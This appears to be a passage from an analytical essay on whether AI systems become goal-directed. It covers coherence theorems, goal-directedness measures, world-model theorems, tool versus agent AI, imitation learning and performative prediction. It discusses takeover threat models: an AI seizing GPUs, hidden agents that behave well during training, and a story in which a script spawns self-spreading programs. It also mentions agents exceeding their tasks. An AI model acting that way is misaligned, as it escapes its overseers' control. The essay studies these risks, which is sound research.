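Another commenter suggested that something like approval direction could let an AI with no long-term aims complete long projects. If a person rated each hour of its work on a six-month project, only the people in charge would need to have the six-month aim, much as a manager can direct an employee who never thinks beyond the end of the day. The commenter conceded that this might perform worse than training on final results, and that the separation between the people's aims and the AI's would disappear if agents got most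 of their power from reinforcement learning. Developers now use reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable outcomes, so the second concession matters more than it did in 2023.

Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, later reviewed the post and voted against including it in a collection of the year's best writing. He thought its central insight was true but familiar. Language models don't push hard toward distant goals of their own accord, which relieves people who worry about AI and disappoints investors hoping for an AI that can found and run a company. Progress toward the AI those investors want would remove the reason for relief.

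Byrnes nevertheless saw three ways out. An AI could want both to finish a long project and to act with integrity, and the second desire could prevail when they conflict, as it does in many people. Or the mechanism that makes the AI persistent could work so that turning against its overseers never looks attractive, even in circumstances unlike its training. Byrnes considered this sound in principle but had doubts about how to do it. Finally, developers could decline to build systems that pursue distant goals autonomously, and keep people in the loop despite the economic pressure not to. Only this last option relies on restricting what the system does. An AI with integrity would still act as if for goals, and its developers would rely on having given it the right ones.

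### Consequentialism in some contexts and not others

Soares described wanting as a matter of degree, which suggests a scale from tools to determined agents. *Context-dependent consequentialism*, an unfinished online dialogue, questions whether one scale is enough. Matt, one of its two participants, distinguishes a system that works toward a fixed goal in every context from one that can work toward goals but whose goals, if any, depend on the context. He thinks high capability requires only the context-dependent kind, and that a fixed goal is far more obviously dangerous.

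Matt's example is an AI that can carry out a six-month machine learning project, which requires it to set objectives, break them into parts, test ideas and revise its plans. It might also know how to hack into a server and take control of extra GPUs, the processors that such work runs on, yet never consider doing so. Matt has in mind a system that has learned to combine humanlike research tactics in new ways, where seizing hardware was never among those tactics, rather than a planner with a rule against theft. In his words, "there doesn't need to be a single dial of consequentialism." The same system could choose chess moves by looking ahead and choose jokes by repeating ones it had come across, without regard to their effect. A system can also know about more things than it uses in planning.

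The other participant accepts that such a program is possible but doubts that training would produce it. Research constantly involves noticing that something is missing, working out where to get it, and using it. A system good enough to make discoveries would have practised this in thousands of contexts, and it would be odd if it failed only when the missing thing was computing power. He claims that in any truly novel six-month project he could find more than ten steps that differ more from the training data than looking for GPUs does. Matt has no refutation, though neither can define "different" in a way that matches how trained networks generalise.

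Matt's best counterexample is the reversal curse, in which a language model may name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but fail to name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. If a model can retrieve a fact in only one direction, its ability to find relevant knowledge may also have arbitrary gaps. His opponent replies that research also teaches general procedures for filling gaps, such as thinking of places where the answer might be, and that these work whatever the missing fact is.

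They then consider a system trained to favour one researcher's style. Matt expects this training to shift which strategies the system comes up with, so that it overlooks some effective ones. His opponent expects the shift to fade. After months on a hard problem, a capable researcher might notice that it never has certain kinds of idea and deliberately try to have them. The same process could gradually remove a learned reluctance to take GPUs.

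A developer who relies on a system to stay within its task is assuming that Matt is right in this exchange, and that assumption gets riskier as the work gets longer and more original. Neither participant offered experimental evidence. Both argued about what a system would be inclined to do, which is easily confused with what it could do if asked.

### Coherence arguments and the twitching robot

None of these disputes had an agreed test. One of Soares's commenters gave a 70% chance to AI writing novels as good as a typical bookstore novel by December 2025, and an 85% chance that, if so, an AI as tool-like as GPT-4 could do it. But he didn't know how to define "tool-like" in terms Soares would accept, and another commenter called that almost the whole disagreement. Formal work defines its terms, so readers can at least see what each conclusion depends on.

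The oldest formal argument for goal-directedness starts from inconsistent preferences. Suppose someone prefers C to A, B to C, and A to B. Gustafsson (2022) explains in *Money-Pump Arguments* that a person who starts with A should be willing to trade it for C, then trade C for B, and finally pay a small sum to trade B for A. The person then has A again but less money, and the same trades can be repeated.

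Avoiding this sort of loss is one motive for the axioms behind expected utility. The expected utility of a lottery, meaning a set of outcomes with probabilities, is

EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … ,

where u(x) is the utility of outcome x and p its probability. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent can be represented as maximising expected utility exactly when its preferences over lotteries satisfy four axioms:

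- completeness (for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or ranks them equally),
- transitivity (if it ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, it ranks X at least as high as Z),
- independence (mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportions, doesn't change which it prefers), and
- continuity (if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some mixture of X and Z is exactly as good as Y).

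*Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction to the field for mathematicians, gives selection against exploitable inconsistencies as one reason to expect agents to behave this way. Writers on alignment took the argument one step further, arguing that advanced AI would avoid exploitable inconsistencies, would therefore maximise expected utility, and would therefore pursue goals.

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, objected to the last step. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) describes his argument that any behaviour maximises some utility function over histories. A history is everything that has happened so far, including the agent's own actions.

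It is easy to construct such a function for a robot that only twitches. Suppose that a random number generator produces a 0 or a 1 every second, and the robot's arm twitches left on 0 and right on 1. Let π(h) be the action that this wiring produces after history h, and define the utility of a complete history as

U = 1 if the robot's action at every step equals π(h), and U = 0 otherwise.

The wired-up robot scores 1 whatever numbers come up, and no robot could score higher, so by this definition it is a perfect maximiser. A robot that ignored the numbers and twitched at random for three seconds would have an expected utility of 1/8.

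If the battery runs out and the arm stops, the function still gives 1, because stopping is what the robot in fact does after that history. The robot therefore has no reason to guard its battery. A robot that maximised its total number of twitches would have a reason to guard it, and might want a larger battery too. Both robots satisfy the axioms, so the axioms can't be what makes the second one worrying. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* accepts that coherence is consistent with any behaviour and doesn't logically require goal-directedness.

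The construction works only because U can depend on every detail of the history. If an agent cares only about what it ends up owning, paying to go around in a circle can't be its best option, and the money pump argument regains some force. In a later discussion of Shah's objection, one participant argued that reinforcement learning would eliminate strange preferences over histories in practice, because training that grades later outcomes will penalize going in circles. Another participant accepted that argument but replied that it adds a premise the coherence argument had left out, namely that the agent cares about outcomes. This reply seems logically right to me, and it usefully shifts the dispute to training. Whether a system acts for outcomes depends on what its training selected, which no theorem about consistent preferences can settle.

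Grace herself defended a weaker version of the original argument, in which coherence pushes agents toward goal-directed behaviour without guaranteeing it.

Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, attacked an earlier step. Writers on AI safety had often cited theorems as showing that an agent that can't be represented as maximising expected utility is liable to pursue dominated strategies, which are worse than another strategy available to it. Thornley went through the cited theorems and found that none of them shows this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem identifies which preferences have a utility representation, but doesn't cover what happens to agents with other preferences.

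Thornley considers completeness the easiest axiom to give up. A job-seeker might have no preference between a post in music and a post in law, and still have none if the music post paid £1,000 less. She could then swap the music post for the law post, swap that for the worse-paid music post, and end up with less than she started with. Thornley's remedy is a policy of never choosing an option that you like strictly less than one you have already turned down. If she follows it, she refuses the worse-paid music post because she has already given up the better-paid one. She avoids the loss, and the policy never requires her to act against a preference.

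Gustafsson takes the opposite view, and claims to have compelling money-pump arguments for completeness, transitivity and independence. A commenter on Thornley's post objected that the same reasoning would let one deny that there are impossibility theorems about voting, since their assumptions don't always hold. Thornley replied that he had only used earlier authors' definition of "coherence theorem". The disagreement matters in practice because Thornley believes that designers who give up completeness have a better chance of building a capable agent that doesn't resist shutdown.

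### Scoring goal-directedness against chance

A utility function for the twitching robot is easy to write down but useless for predicting what the robot will do, because one must already know that to write the function. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* makes the related point, in reply to Shah, that if treating a system as a maximiser is a good way to model it, its behaviour will seem goal-directed, at least to the modeller.

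MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned this idea into a number. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), compares two predictions of a system's decisions. One assumes that the system is optimising a utility function U, and the other treats every option as equally likely. For a system with policy π,

MEG_U(π) = max over π* of E_π[ Σ ( log π*(D | information) − log(1/k) ) ].

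The sum is over the system's decisions D, k is the number of options at each decision, and "information" is whatever the system can observe when it decides. The candidates π* are policies that an optimiser of U might follow at different levels of competence. For each attainable level of expected utility, the candidate is the most random policy that attains it, so the prediction rests on as few assumptions as possible beyond the pursuit of U.

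Their simplest example is a mouse that sees cheese on its left or its right and moves toward it with probability 0.8. Let U be +1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. The candidate policies choose each direction with a probability proportional to exp(β × utility), where β stands for competence. The best predictor has β = log 2, which makes the odds of moving toward the cheese exp(2β) = 4 to 1, matching the mouse. With natural logarithms, the calculation is

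0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 − log 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19.

A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options, and a mouse that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because always avoiding it is as unlikely to happen by accident as always getting it.

In a small simulated world with a cliff, MacDermott and colleagues found that an agent's goal-directedness score fell as they made its moves more random. The score also fell when they enlarged the target region, because success at an easy task is weaker evidence that the agent is aiming for it. They proved that a system scores zero for any outcome it can't influence. They also proved that if an agent can affect a distant outcome only through some nearer set of variables, it scores at least as high for those variables as for the outcome. An evaluator can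 therefore find evidence tomorrow that an agent is aiming at an outcome next week, provided that tomorrow's measurements include everything through which the agent could affect that outcome.

The score depends heavily on the choice of variables. With a flexible enough class of utility functions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score for its own actions, which is the same problem as with the twitching robot. MacDermott and colleagues therefore warn that scoring a language model on the text it outputs would not be very insightful. An evaluator who measures the wrong outcome can also miss a goal, so a low score doesn't show that a system has none. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) criticises this definition on conceptual and technical grounds and concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively.

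MEG also can't distinguish implicit from explicit consequentialism, since a mouse that always finds the cheese out of habit scores the same 0.69 as one that plans. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that interventions like those Kenton and colleagues use might distinguish real goals from spurious ones, but leave this to future work. Even interventions require generous assumptions. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) states that experimenters can in principle identify an agent's goal from its behaviour if they can observe everything and redesign the environment, and if the agent is optimal and generalises perfectly.

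### What a capable agent must know

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that any agent that can achieve a sufficiently varied set of multi-step goals encodes a predictive model of its environment in its policy.

They assume that the environment has finitely many states, that its rules don't change, that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that it observes the state fully. The agent receives a goal as an instruction and chooses actions deterministically. A goal can be a sequence of up to n subgoals, or a choice between such sequences. For every goal of this kind, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Let P be the probability that a given action in a given state leads to another given state. By putting different goals to the agent, an experimenter can then compute an estimate P̂ that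 satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

In the proof, an experimenter offers the agent bets. Suppose that each push on a stuck door has a 70% chance of opening it. The experimenter gives a robot a goal it can meet in two ways. It can press a left button and then see the door open on at most k of its next 100 pushes, or press a right button and then see it open on more than k. The right button gives the better chance of success when k is 69 (about 55%), and the left button does when k is 70 (about 54%). An optimal robot switches buttons between these two values, so the experimenter learns that the probability is about 70% without watching the door.

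For a transition with probability P = 0.5 and an agent with δ = 0.1, the bound on the error is about 0.07 when n is 101 and 0.007 when n is 10,001. Even if an agent succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible one, its behavior reveals the probability to within about 0.02 when n is 10,001. Competence over long sequences therefore requires accurate knowledge even when the agent often fails. Rare events are an exception, because the error can be large relative to a small P and an imperfect agent may not have learned about them at all.

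Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified procedure on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, but the average error still shrank at the predicted rate as the agents became able to handle longer goals.

This result is stronger than a representation theorem, which can assign beliefs and desires even to an agent that acts at random. Here the experimenter recovers facts about the real environment that the agent must have acquired. But the result covers only one of Arbital's four requirements for consequentialism, the ability to predict outcomes. Richens and colleagues state that they prove the existence of a model in the policy, not that the agent uses it to plan. An enormous table listing the right action for every goal and history would satisfy the theorem without searching over options.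 The theorem also does not establish whether an agent that can achieve any goal it is given, the kind Christiano described in his reply to Soares, has a goal when nobody has given it one.

They proved a contrasting result for myopic agents, which pursue only goals that their next action must achieve. Even if such an agent is optimal, no procedure can recover the transition probabilities from its policy. This offers some support for narrow training, since it shows that success at immediate goals doesn't require a world model. But an agent may learn more than its task requires, particularly if its training data include information about what happens later.

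Two papers from 2026 removed some of the assumptions. In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) extended the theorem to agents that randomise and to environments that they can't fully observe. For randomising agents, the theorem requires δ to be below one half, because an agent that picks either button by tossing a coin always has at least half the best possible chance, yet its choices reveal nothing about the door. Below that threshold, an agent that randomises must still learn about the environment, although the estimates are less precise. Cifuentes also showed that a much smaller set of goals is enough.

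Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, replaced the requirement of success at every goal with good average performance. He measures how far an agent's chance of winning a bet falls short of the best available chance, as a fraction of the best. If one option wins 80% of the time and the other 20%, an agent with a shortfall of 3% can choose the worse option at most 4% of the time. To keep its average shortfall low over many such bets, the agent must distinguish the situations in which different options win. When it can't observe the whole state, its memory must distinguish any histories that call for clearly different predictions about the outcomes of these bets.

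Nayebi adds that if the agent's actions count as interventions on the environment, its policy contains approximate answers to questions about what would happen if it took a particular action. This is the causal knowledge a planner needs. The policy doesn't generally contain answers to counterfactual questions, such as what would have happened if the agent had acted differently in a case where it has already seen the result.

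All of these requirements depend on the tasks. As Nayebi points out, no theorem can show that an agent must distinguish between internal states that its goals never test. A system that has to do well on long research projects must therefore learn what its actions lead to over many steps of research. It would also have to learn the effects of switching off its monitoring, for example, if any of its tasks depended on them. Otherwise, it might learn about them incidentally or not at all.

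## Whether narrow outputs keep a system's effects narrow

Designers might hope to keep a system harmless by giving it only narrow tasks, since no theorem implies that a system must learn about things its tasks never test. But "narrow" can refer to several different limits, and each one blocks a different way for the system's outputs to have wide effects.

| What designers limit | Example | Route this closes | Routes this leaves open |
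|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of output | The system displays a route but doesn't steer the car | Acting on the world directly | People or other programs act on the output |
| Subject | It answers only questions about proteins | Advice on unrelated matters, such as how to get more computers | Consequences of the subject itself, such as a new toxin |
| Time horizon | Designers judge each answer within the hour | Accepting a worse result now for a later gain | Brief actions with lasting effects, and long chains of brief actions |
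| Feedback | Designers never score an answer on events that it influenced | Selection for answers that change the world to suit the score | Harm from accurate answers, and goals acquired in some other way |

### Tools that calculate but don't act

Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, made the best-known case for limiting the kind of output an AI produces. He was then helping to run GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and explained why he wouldn't recommend the institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute). He objected partly because the institute assumed that advanced AI would be an agent.

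Karnofsky's model of an alternative to an agent was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one for the driver to follow or ignore. A tool and an agent both calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given a fixed set of data. The agent then carries out that action, while the tool displays it with its likely results and some alternatives. The tool can also recommend collecting more data if that would help. Programmers can build the tool if they can separate the calculation from the execution, which Karnofsky thought was possible in nearly all software.

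A tool that predicts, ranks and searches is already doing consequentialist reasoning. Its safety comes from which consequences it calculates. A route planner calculates what would happen if the driver took the motorway, not what would happen if it *displayed* the motorway. The two calculations can favour different recommendations. Suppose a pension tool compares two savings plans, and clients who ignore its advice end up with nothing. Plan A would leave a client with £80,000, but it is hard to explain and only half of clients follow it. Plan B would leave a client with £60,000, and nine in ten follow it. Plan A is better for clients who follow the advice, but recommending Plan B gives a higher average result, £54,000 against £40,000. A tool that maximised that average would also favour any wording, true or false, that persuaded enough people to comply.

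A commenter on *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* noticed that Karnofsky's outline of such a program doesn't specify which of these questions its prediction function answers. A designer who wants a tool has to specify the first question, and then make sure that training doesn't reward answering the second.

### Services with bounded tasks

Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) proposed getting the benefits of very advanced AI from a large collection of services, each with a bounded task. His example of a service that could become superhuman and remain safe is translation. Knowing more about the world helps a translation system choose the right word, but its task is still to turn one text into another. Designers can therefore limit what a system does without limiting what it knows.

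Drexler applies the same approach to a standard example of danger, in which a superintelligent system told to cure cancer might steal resources or kidnap people to experiment on. He finds it hard to imagine developers treating all of cancer research as one task for one system. Different systems would model cells, carry out experiments and compare proposals, while people oversaw investment and clinical trials, as the law already requires. None of these systems would have the task of improving itself or bringing about some preferred state of the world.

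Drexler also argues that selection would help. Developers keep the components that perform best, and anything a component does outside its task uses up resources, so optimisation tends to remove it. On this view, implicit consequentialism in the selection sense makes systems safer. But the argument covers only side effects that add nothing to the score. If a side effect raises the score, selection keeps it, just as it favoured the hypothetical recommenders that got more clicks by changing their users' tastes. Drexler acknowledges that competition for market share could produce "perversely seductive" behaviour, much as it already produces news that spreads whether or not it is true.

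### Systems that imitate people

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, defend systems that learn to do what a person would do. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they did. A system that took control and let everyone die would therefore be imitating people very poorly, and advanced imitators are likely to imitate people well.

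Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) prove a similar formal result in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. They consider an imitator that starts out knowing nothing and can ask a human demonstrator what to do. If an event would have been unlikely with the demonstrator acting throughout, its probability has an upper bound when the imitator acts instead. The imitator also needs to ask for help less and less often.

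Most arguments that imitators could be unsafe suppose that some part of the system acquires aims of its own. One version, which Cohen and Hutter trace to Yudkowsky, starts from the fact that predicting well sometimes requires deciding what to think about. The part of the system that decides this aims at accuracy, and might conclude that taking over the world would give it more resources for predicting.

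Cohen and Hutter reply that this part would need a model of what its decisions do. In a simple model, they affect only a calculation, which ends when the prediction comes out. A more complicated model adds that the calculation runs on a computer on Earth and could affect the outside world in other ways, perhaps by making the hardware malfunction. Both models fit everything that has happened so far, because engineers build computers to prevent such effects. A learner that prefers simple explanations will adopt the first. It may still know a great deal about the world, which it needs to predict people, but it will have no reason to think its own choices could change the world, and so will see no way to take over anything.

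Another objection is that an imitator of human planners must contain a planner. Cohen and Hutter accept that it may, but point out that a planning routine needs a goal, a list of available actions and a description of their effects to produce anything. If the routine works out which emails a person would send to get some computers manufactured, the result is a list of emails in the machine's memory, and the computers don't get manufactured unless something sends those emails.

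They also consider a hidden agent that imitates well during training so that it can act differently later. Throughout training, its only useful contribution would be to approve the output of the part that does the imitating. A constant "yes" would work equally well, so they expect training to gradually remove the agent. They are less confident about this argument than about the others because it depends on how the network is built.

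The argument is fairly strong, but it claims much less than that a system's effects will stay narrow. People start companies and wars, and a good imitator of someone with a long-term plan will pursue the plan. The human record also comes from people who never had the chance to take control. It can't show how a person would behave if they thought a thousand times faster and could work as a million copies, and an imitator might be in that position.

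It also covers few of the systems people now use. According to Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do*, all leading language models are reinforcement learning agents that a penalty keeps close to a purely predictive model. The penalty grows as the agent's behaviour departs from what the predictor considers likely. Cohen and colleagues show that this constraint can fail when the predictor is Bayesian, meaning it weighs many hypotheses about how a trusted person would act.

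Penalizing an agent for departing from a predictor can constrain it only loosely. Under the usual measure of departure, KL divergence, an agent that always takes an action to which the predictor gives probability p incurs a penalty proportional to ln(1/p), which is about 6.9 for a one-in-a-thousand action and 13.8 for a one-in-a-million action. Making the action a thousand times less likely only doubles the penalty, so a large enough reward can easily outweigh it.

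### Scientist AI

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors propose a non-agentic system called Scientist AI, which would explain the world from observations rather than act in it to imitate or please people. A world model would generate theories that account for the data, and an inference machine would use those theories to answer questions. If this works, the answers won't depend on what a person would have said or would like to hear. That would remove two of the ways that human aims, or distorted versions of them, enter a language model's outputs.

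Bengio and his co-authors suggest using the Scientist AI to speed up scientific research, including research on AI safety, and as a guardrail for agents that other people build. The guardrail is probably the strongest argument for the system, because it would be useful even if people kept building agents. For example, if an agent proposed a bank transfer, the Scientist AI could estimate the probability that the transfer would cause serious harm, and a simple program could block it if the estimate exceeded 1%.

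A guardrail's output is very narrow, a single number, but that number determines which actions take place, so its accuracy matters a great deal. Carey's objection to predicted approval applies here too. Even if a predictor has no goals, an agent that searches through millions of actions can still find one whose danger the predictor has underestimated.

### What people ask an oracle for

An oracle is a system that only answers questions. People will want to ask a very capable oracle how to do things, and a good answer to such a question is a plan. Finding that plan takes consequentialist reasoning, whether the oracle or its user carries out the plan. Limiting the kind of output a system can give therefore stops it from executing the plan itself, but it still has to do the reasoning.

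Yudkowsky developed this point in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, where he called Karnofsky's proposal a "planning Oracle". He listed four things it would need: an understanding of what the user wants, a model of the world, a way of finding good plans without checking every possible one, and a way of explaining them. The search method matters because a planner doesn't find the single best answer to a hard question. Instead, it returns whichever good answer its methods reach most easily, so those methods affect features of the answer that the user never asked about.

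Explanation is harder still. Google Maps can draw its route, but a chess computer's full reason for recommending a pawn move is a tree containing billions of positions. If an oracle recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, people may be unable to check that the protein will fold as predicted. If the designers require plans that users understand, the system is then choosing what to display according to its effect on users' beliefs, which makes the display an action selected for its consequences.

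Karnofsky's separation therefore holds best where a fixed format is enough for people to check the answer, as with a route or a mathematical proof that a computer can verify. In other cases, designers must either accept answers on trust or let the system optimise its explanations, and optimised explanations bring back the problem with the pension tool.

Drexler gives a partial answer for decisions at the highest level. A system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest several excellent options, with the costs and risks of each, and let people choose. He thinks they will usually have time to choose, because even a strategy that includes very fast responses, such as American nuclear strategy, takes years to draw up. But people would still be relying on the system's account of each option's consequences.

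### "Optimality is the tiger"

*Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* (2022), a short story with commentary, argues that a goal-directed system can form around a model that has no goals. The model in the story is a text predictor with nearly every restriction a cautious designer might want. It has no memory between uses and no information about where it is or who is using it. Each step of its processing amounts to perhaps ten seconds of human thought.

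1. The user asks for the best way to get lots of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model recommends two online shops.
2. The user asks for a better way. The model replies with a short script, a program to run from the computer's command line.
3. The script would ask the model for a list of ideas, ask it again for code to carry out each idea, and run all the code.
4. The user reads the script and decides not to run it. This is how the story really ends, but the commentary goes on to imagine the alternative.
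5. Had the script run, some queries might have returned programs that kept track of the time, passed information to later queries and started further queries on other machines.
6. One group of programs might then have started storing its results in a database, become better organised than the others and shut them down.

By the end, the collection of programs pursues paperclips relentlessly, although the model inside it has not changed. Training never favoured such a collection, but it did favour good answers to all sorts of questions, and a program that keeps trying things is a good answer to this one. The commentary grants that the model's answer involved some consequentialist reasoning, since the model had some idea of what the script would do, and calls this "some core shards of consequentialism". Much as with Christiano's machine, the user supplied the goal and the model supplied the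 means, except that this user would never have approved the means.

The story is most convincing up to the point where the model writes the script, because nobody has to run anything for that to happen. A model can propose this kind of loop if it can write code and has learned that language models exist. Everything after that depends on someone running the script. That person would also have to repair it, because the model has no information about how the user runs the model and has invented the command the script uses to call it. The commentary mentions that the command is invented but then describes the imagined results as if it worked.

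Once the loop is running, no later step needs a human decision, because the script executes whatever code comes back. Each step still needs permissions and a lot of competence. The programs spread to other machines only because the computer's command history happened to include a way to reach them. According to the commentary itself, the script might crash, or place a dozen orders for paperclips and stop.

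In 2022 it was reasonable to take some comfort from the user's refusal. Developers have since turned the loop into an ordinary product, the agent, in which a program sends a language model's output to a command line or a browser, returns the result and asks for the next step. Bengio and his co-authors describe the leading companies as increasingly focused on building such systems. An agent's user agrees once, at the start, to run its outputs before knowing what they will be. The story treats this as a rash decision, but it is now the normal way to use a model. The remaining protection comes mostly from permissions, monitoring and the model's training. In 2026 several agents went beyond the tasks their developers had given them.

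This also shows a weakness in limiting a system's time horizon. Every query in the story is brief, and the model never plans beyond a single answer. The long-term direction comes from the program that keeps passing results forward, so someone inspecting any one answer might find nothing wrong. The same question applies to Drexler's collection of bounded services, and he lists the conditions for avoiding "emergent agent-like behaviors" as a subject for further study.

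The user in the story then imposes stricter limits. When the user forbids the model to call itself, it suggests calling a different one. When the user wants only advice on running a paperclip factory, the model helps to invent self-replicating nanotechnology, which anyone could then misuse. Finally, the user restricts it to improving existing technology, and it improves computers so much that somebody else builds a dangerous AI. These later rounds are a less persuasive argument about restricted designs. They show that useful knowledge can have wide effects, but this is also true of the knowledge human scientists produce, and in each case people decide what to build. The commentary concedes that it is easier to refrain when there is no agent.

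### Why people would choose agents

Karnofsky knew that people might build agents anyway to get ahead of their rivals. He argued that programmers willing to take that risk would also ignore any theory of how to build agents safely, so the right response was to stop them from launching such systems. His argument about which design is safer could be correct even if nobody chose that design, but a control scheme will last only if developers keep using it while competing with each other.

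Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that tool AIs will lose to agent AIs for two reasons. The first is economic. Speeding up one part of a process helps less and less as the other parts take up more of the total time, a principle known as Amdahl's law. If a human supervisor takes up half of a trading system's decision time, even an infinitely fast program can only double the system's speed. The better the program gets, the more its owner gains by removing the person.

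The person may also stop being useful. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of computers, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the machine to catch blunders. Later the machine suggested moves and the person picked among them. According to Branwen, from around 2007 mistakes by the human partners, including slips of the mouse, increasingly decided games. People who can't improve on a recommendation tend to approve it without much thought, and at that point the tool is effectively an agent. Yudkowsky had similarly observed that most ordinary software acts without approval. For example, computers move data around in memory and factory robots make movements without a person approving each step.

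Branwen's second argument is that agents will also be more intelligent than tools, because a system that can choose which data to learn from, which experiments to run and how long to think will learn more efficiently than one that can't. He offers what he calls a trivial proof that, with enough data, the best agent is at least as good as the best tool. An agent can always refrain from acting, and enough data lets it learn when acting doesn't help.

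The proof compares performance but not safety, so it explains why people would prefer agents but doesn't show that they must use them. The argument about intelligence also uses "action" very broadly. Branwen's examples include attention mechanisms, which let a neural network devote more processing to some parts of its input than to others. A translation program can do this without affecting anything outside the computer. The kinds of agency that would conflict with a restricted design are those that reach outside it, such as running experiments or searching the internet, and a designer could refuse these while allowing internal ones like attention.

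Drexler's distinction between tactics and strategy sets another limit. Speed matters so much in missile defence and high-frequency trading that people have already automated the decisions, and he expects competition to extend this. But he sees little to gain from automating strategic decisions that take months anyway. Much office work and programming falls between these extremes. A person could check every step of that work, but checking becomes more burdensome as the steps get faster and more numerous.

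In an undated comment on *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction*, one reader judged both sides "fairly wrong". The commenter said that single systems had turned out far more general than supporters of tool AI expected, but were also, surprisingly, "extremely non-agentic". The claim about agency is now out of date, as the commenter had said it might be. The claim about generality still matters, because general ability did come from training that mostly rewarded predicting text. Branwen was right that people would choose to build agents from it.

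### A forecast that makes itself true

Even an accurate tool that stays under supervision can change the world, because people act on its output. Branwen points out that drivers follow Google Maps, so its directions alter the traffic it measures and may make an area more congested. Yudkowsky's reply includes a commenter's example in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the system answers that death is certain and near. The patient then commits suicide, so the forecast comes true and the disease is gone at no cost.

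Machine learning researchers use the term performative prediction for forecasts that affect what they predict. In an invented example of how selection can exploit this, an agency publishes the probability that a bank will fail this year. If the figure is below 20%, depositors leave their money in the bank, and the bank fails with probability 10%. If the figure is 20% or more, they rush to withdraw it, and the bank fails with probability 99%.

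The agency scores its forecasts by log loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what actually happened. Lower scores are better. Write q for the published forecast and f(q) for the probability of failure once the forecast is public. The expected loss is then

L(q) = −f(q) ln q − (1 − f(q)) ln(1 − q).

| Published forecast | Probability that the bank fails | Expected log loss |
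|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.325 |
| 50% | 99% | 0.693 |
| 99% | 99% | 0.056 |

Published forecasts of 10% and 99% would each match the bank's resulting probability of failure. But the 99% forecast gets a much better score, because a nearly certain event is easier to predict than an uncertain one. Suppose the agency tries a forecaster who says 10% and one who says 99% on separate groups of 1,000 similar banks, and keeps whichever scores better. About 100 banks fail in the first group and 990 in the second, and the agency keeps the forecaster who said 99%. By selecting for accuracy, the agency has chosen a forecaster whose forecasts cause bank runs, although neither of them aimed to cause any.

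The usual limits on outputs would not prevent this, since the output is already a single number about one bank over one year. A limit on feedback does prevent it. Suppose the agency scores only forecasts that it kept sealed until the year was over. Depositors do not see them during the year, so the bank fails with probability 10% whatever the forecast. A forecast of 10% still has an expected loss of 0.325, but a forecast of 99% now has an expected loss of about 4.15. The honest forecast scores much better because the forecaster can no longer make the outcome more predictable.

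The slope of the loss shows where the pressure comes from. If f changes smoothly, then

dL/dq = (q − f(q)) / (q(1 − q)) + f′(q) ln((1 − q)/q).

The first term pushes the forecast toward the true probability. The second term comes from the forecast's influence on events. It disappears where f′ is zero, which is everywhere if the forecasts are sealed or the training data consist of past events that the system could not have affected. If higher forecasts make failure more likely, the second term pushes forecasts above 50% up and those below 50% down, toward whichever outcome is easier to make certain.

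Ordinary supervised training leaves out the second term even when the forecasts are public. It treats each recorded outcome as a fixed fact and adjusts the forecast to fit. In the bank example, a forecaster that started near 10% would stay there, and one that started at 50% would move up to 99%. Reinforcement learning on live scores, by contrast, strengthens whatever forecast did well, including through its effects. It would need to try forecasts on both sides of 20% to discover the advantage, because depositors' behaviour changes abruptly there.

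Sealing the forecasts in training leaves open what happens when the agency later publishes one. If the system has learned how depositors respond to bad news, either 10% or 99% would be accurate once published, and its training gave it no reason to prefer or avoid the bank run. The agency could instead ask for the probability of failure if nobody saw the forecast, which is 10% here. This resembles Karnofsky's tool, which evaluates a route without considering the effect of displaying it. Users would have to accept some loss of accuracy, because the answer might be wrong once published if even a modest warning alarms people.

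The limit on feedback must also apply to everyone who chooses between forecasters. If banks and newspapers subscribe to the agency with the best published record, or a developer compares several versions of its model on live results and keeps the most accurate one, forecasts that influenced their own outcomes again help determine which forecaster is chosen.

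## Experiments on what training selects for

The recommender and bank calculations showed that selection can favour effects on the world that nobody asked for, if those effects raise the score. Researchers have tested whether real training processes find and keep such effects by changing one feature of training, such as how far ahead rewards count or whose feedback is used, and observing what the system learns to do.

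### Selection among short-sighted learners

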